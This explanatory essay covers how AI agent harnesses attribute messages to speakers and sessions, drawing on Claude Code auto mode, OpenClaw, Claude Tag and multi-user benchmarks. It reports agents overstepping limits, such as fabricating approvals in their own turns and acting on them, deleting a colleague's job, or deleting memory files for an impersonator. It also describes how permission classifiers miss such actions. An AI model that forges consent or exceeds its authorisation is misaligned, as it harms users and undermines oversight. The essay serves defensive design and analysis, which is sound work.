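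Labels do have some effect when a message's style doesn't reveal who wrote it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models the same message labelled as coming from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 of them, the model's internal state distinguished the message when it had the assistant label. Only seven models, all among those 13, could say that the message was their own. Eight of the other 12 models could reason before answering, but even then they claimed at most 8% of their own messages.

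Li and colleagues also edited the mark directly in six of the models. When they replaced it with the values from a user's message, the models stopped recognising their own messages. The reverse edit made them identify a user's message as their own, though the effect was slight in some cases. The edits also changed how models behaved in a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. A model's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions did not predict how well it could recognise its own messages, so a more capable model may not be better at this.

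Some evidence suggests that models lose track of who said what in long conversations. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a memory test from psychology. Six models saw word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word, and then had to say who supplied it. When asked immediately, they recognised all of their own words. When asked after a whole list, they were right about 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%. Without feedback on their answers, they were right about only 38% of their own words and attributed the rest to the user. Their confidence after the delay was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

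That error is in the same direction as "no that was your message". But the lists had only 10 or 20 pairs, so the test shows that models lose track after a delay but provides little evidence about nearly full context windows. The models were also older and smaller than those in Claude Code. Ye and colleagues' classifier and Li and colleagues' edits require access to a model's weights, so people outside Anthropic cannot apply them to Claude.

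### The two fixes

Claude Code normally asks for the user's approval before it runs a risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides instead. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes the agent's own text, so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and also removes tool outputs, which might contain malicious instructions.

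This design depends heavily on the harness labeling user messages correctly. The classifier judges consent from a small amount of text, which excludes a "Yes, please deploy" that the agent writes in its own turn but includes any machine's message that the harness labels as the user's.

Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.183 on 18 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026). The release notes list a fix for scheduled tasks and webhooks "being treated as keyboard input". Claude Code now treats them as task notifications, which cannot approve a pending action in auto mode.

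Version 2.1.205 followed around 7 or 8 July, according to the dates in Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026). Since then, notices about background tasks have included a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic says this is meant to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The same version added an auto mode rule that blocks tampering with the files where Claude Code records conversations.

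Suppose Lund's practice uses Claude Code in auto mode to rebuild its website. The agent has asked her whether to publish the new version, and she is out visiting a building site. Meanwhile, a job that checks the site's links finishes and sends a notice. What happens next depends on where the job ran:

| Where the job ran | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| On an outside server, which reports by webhook | The harness treats the notice as something Lund typed, so it can approve the publication. | The harness treats it as a task notification. The agent can read that the links work, but the publication still needs approval. |
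| In the background of the agent's own session | The notice prompts the model to continue. It may write "Yes, go ahead and publish" and act on it. | The notice also states that no human input has occurred. The model may still write the false approval, but it has just read a statement that contradicts it. |

The change for webhooks is stronger because ordinary code applies it. The harness records which channel each message came through, and the message's wording can't alter that record, whether it reads "link check finished" or "approved, please publish". The rule can still fail if the harness records the wrong channel, as it did before June, but a programmer can find that mistake and correct it for every session at once.

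The sentence in the background notice works only if the model gives it enough weight. Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about who is speaking influence models, so the sentence probably helps. But they also found that style can outweigh a label, and the false approval comes after the sentence and is written in a user's style. Suppose the model invents an approval after one in 2,000 notices that arrive while a question is pending, and the sentence prevents 95% of these. Across 500,000 such notices a day, false approvals would fall from 250 to about 12. A rule in code that accepted approvals only from the keyboard would stop all 250, as long as the agent could not bypass the rule.

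The webhook fix matters more now than it did in June because Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to its changelog for late October and early November, Anthropic also stopped users who write their own list of allowed actions from accidentally switching off the built-in rule on scheduled tasks. In some cloud sessions, it also stopped add-on scripts from replacing the user's answer to a question from the agent.

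The user's turn in the model's input can still contain text that the user didn't write. Until 4 November, text that a mod (an add-on that Claude can write itself) attached to a prompt was sent as a system message, but it now stays in the user's turn. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in July Claude Code also stopped using the system role for its mid-conversation reminders to one model, Sonnet 5. There may be good technical reasons for both changes, but the changes are a reason for the harness to keep its own record of what the user typed.

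### Approvals that neither fix covers

It is unclear whether either fix would have stopped Dwyer's agent from publishing his typos. He had turned off permission checks, so the agent didn't need approval, and he reports no background notice that could have included a warning. Auto mode might have helped, because its default rules block production deployments and its classifier would have found no request for one in his messages.

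Even in auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and undo such changes. The false approval in the comment on Young's post was for this kind of edit, to a file of standing instructions. If the commenter hadn't interrupted, a preference that nobody had expressed could have guided the agent's later work.

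By design, a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as a user message, so everything in them looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a job, while the software can still identify the instruction as the agent's choice. A second check reviews what the subagent did before its results go back. Messages sent from one session to another raise the same problem, and Claude Code no longer lets them carry the user's authority.

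A system can also treat a genuine approval as consent to an action the user didn't approve. Anthropic tested auto mode on a small sample of 52 cases from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. For example, it took a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

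Other products have the same weakness. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three widely used coding agents. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. In one case, the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete files that belonged to somebody else. The user's message was real and correctly labelled, so a better source label would not have prevented the error.

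Some of these errors are false matches of the kind that record linkage tries to prevent. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. Auto mode should now block this, because the user never named that job. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's search, so it can't distinguish a job number found on the cluster from one the model made up.

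A short answer can also be matched to the wrong question. Suppose Lund's agent asks whether to publish the website. While she is typing "yes", a background job finishes, and the agent adds a question about deleting the old site. Her "yes" comes from the keyboard, so it passes any test of its source, but it now appears below the wrong question. The harness could prevent this by giving each request an ID and attaching her answer to the request that was on her screen when she began to type. It could also void the answer if the request has changed since then, for example because the agent has edited the new site. If her bookkeeper uses the same computer, the keyboard label won't show which of them typed "yes".

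## How workplace assistants route a message to a session

A coding agent usually serves one person at one keyboard, but an assistant in an office chat service receives messages from many people in many places. Its harness therefore has to choose a conversation history, called a session, for each message before the model reads it. Most harnesses use a session key, a string that ordinary code builds from platform data such as the channel, sender and thread. Messages with the same key join the same session. The code doesn't estimate how likely a message is to belong to a session, so the key comes with no linkage confidence.

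A badly chosen key can still cause either kind of error. Solace's *Sessions*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, warns operators that the wrong key either turns every message into a new conversation (a missed match) or merges two unrelated conversations (a false match). The software will repeat the error with every message until someone changes the configuration.

Even sensible keys involve a trade-off. For Microsoft Teams, Solace builds the key from the chat's ID and the date. It leaves out the user's identity because looking that up sometimes fails, which would split one chat across several sessions. But including the date can also split a chat. If the assistant asks Lund a question on Monday evening and she answers on Tuesday morning, her answer lands in a new session that doesn't contain the question.

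### OpenClaw's keys

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can message from Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and other services. A program called the gateway receives every message and keeps all the histories. As OpenClaw's *Channel routing* explains, replies go back to the channel the message came from under fixed rules, and the model has no say in it. The key for a Slack channel looks like this:

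`agent:main:slack:channel:C0456`

Here "main" is the agent's name and C0456 is Slack's ID for the channel. If someone replies in a thread, OpenClaw adds the thread's ID to the end of the key, so each thread has its own history.

Direct messages follow a separate setting. The table shows the key for a message that Alice (Telegram ID 123456789) sends to the agent on Telegram. The key uses the format in the February 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Session Management*; newer pages write "direct" instead of "dm".

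| Setting | Key | Who shares the history |
|---|---|---|
| main (the default) | `agent:main:main` | Everyone who sends the agent a direct message, on any service |
| per-peer | `agent:main:dm:123456789` | Anyone with that sender ID, on any service |
| per-channel-peer | `agent:main:telegram:dm:123456789` | That sender on Telegram only |

A fourth setting also adds the account that received the message, for agents with several accounts on one service.

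OpenClaw illustrates the danger of the default with an example of two users. Alice writes to the agent about something private, such as a medical appointment. Bob then asks it, "What were we talking about?" Both messages have the session key `agent:main:main`, so the model may answer Bob from Alice's messages. The false match happens before the model sees Bob's question, so this can occur even when Bob attacks nothing and the model reads its history correctly.

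OpenClaw recommends `per-channel-peer` when several people can message the agent, but it has kept `main` as the default. OpenClaw's *The main session* explains that the product is a personal agent first, and its owner can ask something on a phone and follow up on a laptop without losing the context. The shared history prevents missed matches for one person but causes false matches when a second person gets access. If someone runs OpenClaw's security audit command and it detects several senders, it recommends isolation.

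OpenClaw also separates history from permissions. Even when direct messages share the main history, it applies its tool limits under a different key for each outside chat, so a stranger's message doesn't run with the permissions of a session on the owner's machine. This limits what Bob can make the agent do, but the agent can still tell him about Alice's appointment.

### Joining accounts by declaration

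Isolating senders can also separate one person's accounts. Alice has one ID on Telegram and another on Discord, so the agent treats her as two people. The operator can list both IDs under the name "alice" in the identityLinks setting. OpenClaw then uses that name in the key instead of either ID, so under per-peer both accounts produce `agent:main:dm:alice`.

According to the February documentation, identityLinks also joins accounts under per-channel-peer. But the key shown for that setting still includes the service, so Alice would have one key for Telegram and another for Discord. An operator who wants a single history should use per-peer or send a test message from each account to check whether they share a session.

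Record linkage would estimate from names and other details whether the two accounts belong to one person. With identityLinks, somebody who knows Alice states that they do. This is usually more reliable, but if the operator pastes Bob's ID into Alice's list by mistake, all of his later messages join her history. The list also goes out of date. On a service that identifies people by phone number, a link can remain after the person stops using the number.

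### What passes between separate sessions

Sessions with different keys have separate histories, but the agent may still be able to read one session from another. By default, OpenClaw gives the main session tools for looking into other sessions and short notices about activity in group chats. It also loads one long-term memory file into every fresh session. If the agent has noted Alice's appointment in that file, isolating her direct messages may not prevent Bob from learning about it.

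In February 2026, the vulnerability database OSV published *CVE-2026-27004*, an advisory that these tools could expose one person's transcripts to another where people who did not trust each other shared an agent. The severity was medium, and the practical impact on a single trusted user was limited. The fix, described in OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65*, added a setting for how far the tools can reach, which was meant to default to "tree" (a session and the ones it has started). By December the documentation gave the default as "all", so an operator with several users should check the setting.

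Another advisory that month, GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026), concerned messages that one OpenClaw session sent to another. The messages reached the sessions they were addressed to, but OpenClaw stored them as user messages without recording their source. The receiving session could therefore mistake them for a person's instructions, much as Claude Code did with some automatic notices.

### Claude Tag's threads

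Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, was still in public beta in December 2026, so its details may change. When someone tags @Claude with a task that needs more than a quick answer, Claude opens a session in a thread under the message. The session gets its own sandbox, an isolated computer where Claude runs code and keeps working files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*, each later reply in the thread continues the session. Two threads in the same channel have separate sessions and sandboxes.

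Claude releases the sandbox a few minutes after it finishes a turn, but Anthropic keeps the transcript, so a reply the next morning reaches a session that still has the question. In May 2026, OpenClaw started a new session at 4 a.m. every day by default, which would have separated a question asked on Monday from a "yes" sent on Tuesday. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Session management*, automatic resets are now off unless the operator turns them on.

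Anyone in the channel can steer a thread's session by replying, without tagging Claude again. This suits shared work, but a misplaced reply is hard to withdraw. If a colleague posts "go ahead" in the wrong thread and then deletes it, Claude isn't notified and keeps the text it has read. An edit reaches Claude only as a note with the old and new wording. Anthropic advises people to correct themselves in a new reply.

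### Whose access the assistant uses

In a channel, Claude uses its own accounts in the connected tools. An administrator decides what each channel can reach, and Anthropic promises that this access never depends on who is asking. The credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them to requests that the administrator's rules allow.

Access therefore depends on where a message is posted, not on who posts it. If the practice connects its accounts folder to the invoices channel, anyone in the channel can ask Claude to summarise a document from the folder, even if they couldn't open it themselves. The bookkeeper can also reply "go ahead" in the hotel's thread and steer the session as easily as Lund can. The key can't encode Lund's rule that only she approves revised invoices, so she would have to put it in the channel's instructions or memory and rely on the model to apply it.

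Personal connectors are tools a person has added to their own Claude account, such as a calendar or an email inbox. If Lund asks Claude in a channel to find a free half-hour, Claude asks her, in a prompt only she can see, whether it may use her calendar. If she agrees, it does the work under her name in a session only she can open. She can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel.

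Anthropic describes two protections for such a task. Other people's requests can't use Lund's connectors, even in her thread; they run with the channel's access. Claude is also "designed to" take direction only from her and to treat what others write as information. This second protection is less certain than the access rule because it depends at least partly on the model's behaviour.

When someone in a thread asks Claude to post in another channel, Claude adds a line saying on whose behalf it is posting. The line names whoever last addressed Claude in that thread, who may not be the person who made the request. If Lund asks for a summary and the bookkeeper adds a remark before Claude posts it, the line could name the bookkeeper.

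### Messages outside any thread

A message at the top level of a channel has no thread ID to match. In Claude Tag, a separate session belonging to the channel itself reads these messages. A small classifier used to look at each one in isolation and decide whether Claude should act. Since August 2026, as Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes, Claude has read the message in the context of the whole channel and chosen one of four moves:

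- reply in the channel;
- start deeper work in a new thread;
- route the message to work it already has open;
- say nothing.

Because of the third move, Claude Tag now attaches messages by a fixed rule inside threads and by a model's judgement at the top level. Anthropic reports that Claude became about 30% better at telling when to respond unprompted, but the announcement has no figure for how often a routed message reaches the right piece of work.

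### "Go ahead" in the wrong place

Suppose the practice has a Slack channel for invoices. The bookkeeper has asked the assistant to prepare the hotel's revised invoice, and the assistant replies in the thread under that request, "The new amount is ready. Shall I send it?" Lund reads this on her phone and types "go ahead" into the channel's main message box instead of the thread.

| Design | History the message joins | What the agent has to go on | Result |
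|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, no mention of the agent | The channel's session | Earlier top-level messages, but not the thread's history | Missed match, and possibly a false match with another question |
| OpenClaw, agent mentioned | Usually a new thread session under "go ahead" | No history from the channel's session, by default | Missed match |
| Claude Tag, no mention | The channel's own session | The channel's history and the work it has open | Right match, missed match or false match, depending on the model's choice |
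| Claude Tag, Claude mentioned | The channel's own session | The same | The same choice, except that Claude should reply |

According to OpenClaw's *Slack threads and sessions*, OpenClaw sends an ordinary top-level message to the channel's session rather than to the thread that contains the question. If the operator requires people to mention the agent and Lund doesn't, her message doesn't prompt it to act and the invoice waits. If she does mention it, OpenClaw normally starts a session for a new thread, with "go ahead" as the first message. The agent then has her approval without the question it answers. It will probably ask her what she means, which takes her a minute but does no harm.

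The danger arises when an agent reads every message in the channel. Suppose it had asked at the top level, an hour earlier, whether to order prints of the school's drawings. Its history now shows that question followed by "go ahead", so it orders the prints and leaves the hotel's invoice unsent. One message has caused both a false match and a missed match. The agent may have tools for searching other sessions, but it has no obvious reason to use them when its history looks complete.

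Claude Tag can do better here because it can route the message to the hotel's thread. If that thread holds the only pending question, the model will probably get it right. If the hotel, the school and the couple all have invoices waiting in separate threads, "go ahead" fits all three, and Claude Tag should ask in the channel which one Lund means.

After about an hour with no activity in the channel or its threads, Claude replaces the channel's session with a new one that doesn't retain what the old one was working on. Claude can still read the channel's history, but it has to work out again which questions are open. In a busy channel, Claude stops reading top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted, and starts again when somebody mentions it. If Lund's "go ahead" arrived in between, it would be a missed match that no model had considered. Anthropic describes these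 limits as approximate.

Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* lists ways to make the behaviour more predictable. Members can tell Claude to respond in a channel only when someone mentions it. Claude then has fewer chances to attach a stray "go ahead" to the wrong job, but it also won't act on one meant for an open thread unless the message mentions it. If a session has already picked up the wrong context, a restart command archives that session and starts a new one.

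These outcomes would be the same if the bookkeeper had written the message. The key for a Slack channel or thread contains no sender, so her "go ahead" would join the same history as Lund's. Slack does supply the sender's ID, but a harness would need a separate rule to check it against a list of people who may approve invoices.

### A reply sent to another session's thread

A session key controls which history an incoming message joins, but not necessarily where the agent sends its output. In mid-2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor described such a case in a forum post, *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage*. This is a single user's report, and the thread does not establish the cause.

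The user had two agent sessions and expected them to be isolated. The first had used a link to a Slack thread. In the second, the user asked for a review of a code change and gave only its GitHub link. The agent correctly posted the review on GitHub, but it also replied in the first session's Slack thread. The user's steps include approving the posting when prompted, so a confirmation step did not prevent the mistake.

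A support reply in the thread suggested two contributing causes. Chats in the same Cursor window can, by design, draw on one another's recent context. The user's own review workflow may also have posted to any Slack thread it could find, perhaps one it had saved in a file during an earlier run. The reply recommended running separate work in separate windows and posting to Slack only if the current request includes a Slack link.

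That second piece of advice would also help Lund's assistant. Her practice could require the software to take the recipient's address from the invoice's record, so that an address left in the conversation from another job wouldn't affect where the invoice goes.

### Routers that pick one task

Other systems use a model to attach every message. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets Discord communities design their own bot. Members write tasks, each with a trigger and an action. For example, when someone posts an advertisement in the wrong channel, the bot might suggest a better channel. A model called the orchestrator uses each new message, the name of its channel and the list of triggers to determine which task applies.

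The orchestrator's instructions tell it to return the ID of the most relevant task, or 0 if none fits. It has no way to report how confident it is, name a second candidate or ask a question. If two jobs for the hotel were equally likely, as in the record linkage example, an orchestrator limited to this format would return one of the two IDs, and its answer would look the same as if the evidence had clearly favoured that job. Wang and colleagues' voice assistant does not have this limit because it gives every option a probability.

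Botender can use the simpler format with little risk. Its tasks are standing instructions, so a message usually has to match a kind of situation rather than one particular open job, and a wrong choice produces an unwanted reply in a chat channel. Each reply shows the name of the task that triggered it, so members can see what went wrong and propose a better trigger. Before anyone saves a change, the software reruns the community's saved test cases. Kuo and colleagues tried the system on six servers for five days to study how communities design bots. The trial was not designed to test how accurately the orchestrator sorts messages.

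The format would be riskier if the bot could do more, such as ban users, which Kuo and colleagues say the architecture could support in future. The format would also be a poor fit for approvals, because this version handles one message at a time. If a user replied "go ahead", the orchestrator would not have the question being answered, so it would have to return 0 or guess.

Claude Tag also shows people which work a reply belongs to, by posting replies from a thread's session under a name such as "Claude [debugging a failing deploy]". If Lund's "go ahead" produced a reply from "Claude [ordering the school's prints]", she could see the mistake at once, although the order might already have gone out.

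### What a fixed key can guarantee

A fixed key can guarantee separation by sender and place. Under per-channel-peer, Bob cannot get his message into Alice's history by rewording it, because the key does not depend on the wording. An operator can check this with two test accounts, and the result will hold for every later message until someone changes the software or its settings. A model that routes each message by its content cannot guarantee the same separation. The fixed key's guarantee covers only the history, so the operator also has to restrict any tools and shared memory that reach across sessions. It also assumes that the sender ID belongs to the person using the account.

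Some systems check both the key and the sender. For certain clients, Solace returns a session ID that the client must send back to continue the conversation, and it accepts the ID only from the user who received it. This prevents someone else from joining the session with an ID copied from a forwarded message. A help desk system that checks only the ticket number would admit anyone who had that number.

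Neither a session key nor an email's headers can guarantee that a person is writing about the job that started the thread. Lund might reply in the hotel's thread, "Fine, and send the school's as well." The rule attaches her whole message to the hotel's session, even though part of it is about the school. If the assistant does as she asks, both clients' figures will end up in the same session history.

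She might also have two threads open and type "go ahead" under the hotel's invoice when she means the school's. The sender and place are right and the key works as intended, but the approval was meant for another job. A doctor makes the same mistake when she orders a drug with the wrong patient's record open. The assistant has no evidence of the error unless Lund's words or recent activity point to the school.

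## Tests of agents that serve several people at once

A session key can route the right messages to a model, but the model still has to distinguish between the people who wrote them. Researchers have tested whether models can do this since late 2025, mostly by giving them messages from several simulated people and scoring the responses.

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues released their tests as Muses-Bench. They put everyone's words in a single user message and labelled each person's words by name. The current version covers 26 models and three office scenarios.

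In the instruction scenario, two to ten people with different levels of authority send requests that may conflict. A chief executive might halt a project while an engineer asks for help to continue it. The model lists the requests it accepts, and an F1 score measures how closely its list matches the correct one. In other cases it must carry out the requests that prevail, such as writing a report of under 100 words. A program then checks how many constraints the model met.

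In the access scenario, the model controls access to a restricted document and has a list of the people who may read it. Its privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing from the document, and its utility score is the share of authorised people who receive what they ask for. In the meeting scenario, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
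|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The better models choose well between conflicting requests but are much worse at arranging meetings. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never gave the document to the wrong person, but it also didn't give it to about 40% of the people entitled to it. An assistant like that would rarely act on the bookkeeper's approval of an invoice, but it would often ignore Lund's too.

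Privacy scores also fell during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a test with a single question at the start would have overstated its privacy, which matters for an agent that runs for days.

### Who spoke and who should prevail

An assistant that follows the bookkeeper instead of Lund may have attributed the bookkeeper's words to Lund, or it may have attributed each message correctly but misjudged who has authority. The table's scores don't distinguish these errors, but some of Yang and colleagues' other experiments help to.

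The tests used three formats for the speaker's name: a phrase such as "Lund says", a name followed by a colon, and XML tags around the message. In the access scenario, the format affected the results much less than the choice of model did. Every format gave the model the correct name, so this result shows only that models can read all three, and a model may still lose track of a name after reading it.

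Yang and colleagues also ran controls on four models. In one, they took cases with conflicting requests and showed the model only the requests of one person with the highest authority, so it had no conflict to settle and no one else to confuse that person with. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 71.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 49.7% to 55.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and it fell from 73.6% to 66.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confusion between people therefore probably doesn't explain most of the constraints that GPT-5.2 and Claude missed.

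In another control, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority came from owning the task, not from title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the other three models each changed by less than one point. The labels still identified every speaker, so Claude's extra errors were about whose instruction to follow. It seems to have relied partly on seniority. In Lund's office, such a model might follow a visiting finance director over the junior architect who runs the job.

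The meeting tests provide better evidence that models have trouble telling participants apart, because the task doesn't rank participants by authority. Yang and colleagues kept everyone's calendar the same but let one organiser speak for the whole group. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models. Part of this gain may come from having fewer people to negotiate with, but some failures look as if the model lost track of who said what. In one, Llama 3 70B announced that everybody had agreed to 10:30 on Wednesday, although a participant had just said he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00.

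Telling the models explicitly who everyone was did not reliably improve their accuracy. Adding a registry of verified identities and authority levels, along with a procedure for settling conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The other two models showed no clear change.

Testing a model with one person at a time can also be misleading. In the group version of the access scenario, GPT-5.2 revealed nothing to unauthorised people and served 60.3% of authorised ones. In reruns of the same episodes without the other speakers, its privacy score fell to 68.1 and its utility score rose to 99.5.

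### Several tasks at once

In each Muses-Bench case, the people all deal with the same situation. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) instead ran several unrelated tasks through one agent. They built the test to study attacks but also measured how the agent handled ordinary work.

One multi-user test adapted tasks from existing single-user tests by dividing the necessary information between simulated users. In a flight booking, for instance, one traveller has the dates and another has the payment details. Each user saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent saw everything.

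With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the average success rate improved slightly when the agent handled two tasks instead of one, held up through three or four, and then fell. The number of tool calls per task declined at first, because the agent could reuse what it had already looked up, but rose sharply at five tasks. Patlan and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent having to recover from confusion between the tasks.

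GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and newer models may handle more. The result suggests that loading every job into one history is a bad idea, but an assistant with 40 open jobs won't necessarily fail, since its harness can keep most of them out of the model's input.

### Sorting people into task groups

Patlan and colleagues tried to keep the tasks separate. When a user first wrote to the agent, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the message to an existing task group or a new one. After that, the agent had access only to the messages and tool results of that user's group.

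This stopped instructions in one group from affecting another in all three settings, although people could still influence others in their own group. The effect on ordinary work was mixed:

| Setting | Tasks available | Success with one shared history | Success with task groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Airline | 50 | 46.7% | 44.1% |
| Workspace | 40 | 72.0% | 75.1% |

Patlan and colleagues blame the lower success in the Slack and airline settings on classification errors that deprived people of context they needed, which is consistent with missed matches. Suppose one traveller has given the agent a booking number, and her companion then writes to choose a seat. If the classifier treats his message as the start of a new task, the agent can't see the booking number and may fail to change the seat. If the classifier instead puts him in another group of travellers,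 he loses the booking number and also gains that group's details, which is both a missed match and a false match. The researchers do not break the errors down into missed and false matches.

The percentages are uncertain because there were few tasks. The drop in the Slack setting amounts to about three of its 21 tasks, and the changes in the other two settings amount to little more than one task each. The workspace result may mean that a shorter history helped the agent slightly more than wrong groupings hurt it, or it may be due to chance.

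Two features of the design would cause trouble in an office. The classifier decides at a person's first message, when it has the least evidence, and the decision then limits what the agent can see. MURMUR also assigns each user to exactly one task. Lund works on all 40 jobs, so the practice would need to assign each of her messages to a task separately.

### One person's convention applied to another

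An agent can keep track of which user gave an instruction and still apply it to the wrong one. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent applies one user's harmless instruction to another user. In their example, a user of a hospital database asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition and answers 2 instead of 0.

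The researchers tested GPT-4o with two hospital databases and with MURMUR's Slack setting. The earlier user's convention caused errors in 57% to 71% of the later runs, depending on the setting. The researchers wrote conventions that could cause errors and used only tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly, so these figures don't estimate how often this would happen in an office. But they show how readily this agent treated a personal preference as a general rule. If Lund's bookkeeper asked for totals without tax, Lund might later receive a total without tax and not know it.

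The researchers then had a model remove personal conventions from each exchange before the agent saved it. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. There the agent also saved and reused the code it had written, and a convention can remain in code after it has been removed from the text.

### The owner's name in a new channel

In all these tests, the names on the messages are right. But in one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of exploratory experiments with live agents, a researcher who did not own the agent changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's user ID had not changed and refused to treat them as the owner.

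The researcher then opened a new private channel with the agent under the same display name. In that channel, the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It judged the person mainly by name and tone, accepted them as the owner, and deleted its memory files at their request.

This is a single case, and several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded. The agent's ability to resist also depended on a condition that held in only one channel. Starting a fresh session there protects privacy, as it does with fixed session keys, but also discards what the agent has learned about who is who.

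*Agents of Chaos* recommends putting the owner's permanent user ID, as well as the display name, in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. This would partly solve the problem on Discord, but it still leaves the comparison to the model rather than code.

The remedy also works only within one platform, because Lund's Discord ID would not identify her anywhere else. Somebody would have to link her accounts by hand, as with OpenClaw's identityLinks. Where a service provides no stable ID, the agent needs other proof, such as a cryptographic signature or confirmation through an already known account.

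### Memory for each person

An agent that knows who is speaking can look up only that person's history. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice assistant for shared homes that works this way. The assistant turns each utterance into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then compares the list with stored voices. If one matches, it loads that person's profile and past conversations. Otherwise it creates a new user.

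To test it, the researchers paired 30 simulated users and had the members of each pair take turns asking questions, for 300 turns in total. They measured whether each answer resembled the right person's profile more than the other person's, after adjusting for the subject of the question. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Memory | Answers closer to the right person |
|---|---|
| One mixed history, no profiles | 35.7% |
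| Separate histories, fixed profiles | 60.3% |
| Separate histories, profiles updated after each turn | 61.3% |

With a mixed history, the assistant did worse than chance because it picked up details from the other person. A rock fan who asked about clothes received advice about pastel hair and floral make-up, which came from the other user's questions about Easter. Separate memory produced nearly all the improvement, and updating the profiles added one point. A bland answer that suits anyone can be scored either way, so the 61.3% result doesn't mean that the assistant used the wrong person's information in the other 38.7% of answers.

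The test also provides little evidence about what happens when the assistant misidentifies the speaker. The researchers checked voice recognition separately on 50 recordings of five synthetic voices, and it identified all 50 correctly. Even a system that was wrong 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right. Real homes have background noise, relatives who sound alike and people with colds. If the system fails to recognise a resident, it gives her an empty profile, which is a missed match, but if it mistakes her for her sister, it loads her sister's history.

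Group conversations are harder, because the agent can't just give each person a separate history. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on questions whose correct answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" might mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, and a simple keyword search answered 43.2%. The benchmark includes only questions that a basic search agent had failed, so scores would be higher on everyday questions.

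They trace part of the weakness to memory systems designed for one user. When such a system stores a new statement, it replaces any earlier one that conflicts with it. That is sensible if one person has changed her mind. But if the hotel's manager wants the work finished by May and its finance director wants it delayed until July, the system should keep both statements and record who made each.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps the original messages alongside separate summaries for each person and for the group. The system still relies on the harness for a correct list of members and correct names on the messages. It also still has difficulty with people who have several aliases and with events that unfold in parallel.

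### Working out who is being addressed

In a shared room or a busy channel, some messages are meant for someone other than the agent. If Lund says "go ahead" to an architect and the agent takes it as the answer to its own question, it has identified the speaker correctly but mistaken whom Lund was addressing.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested when three open models chose to respond in conversations between two people and an agent. The researchers generated 40 of these conversations in a simulated 3D room, with 1,200 turns in total, and each model decided on every turn whether to respond. The researchers also varied which personal profiles the models had and whether a line of text told them which way each person was facing, which gave 18,000 decisions.

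On the 880 turns where the wording made clear who was being addressed, Qwen3.6 was right 99.5% of the time and Mistral Small 3.2 98.6%. The third model, Nemotron 3, also responded to 61.9% of the remarks that people clearly meant for each other, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis.

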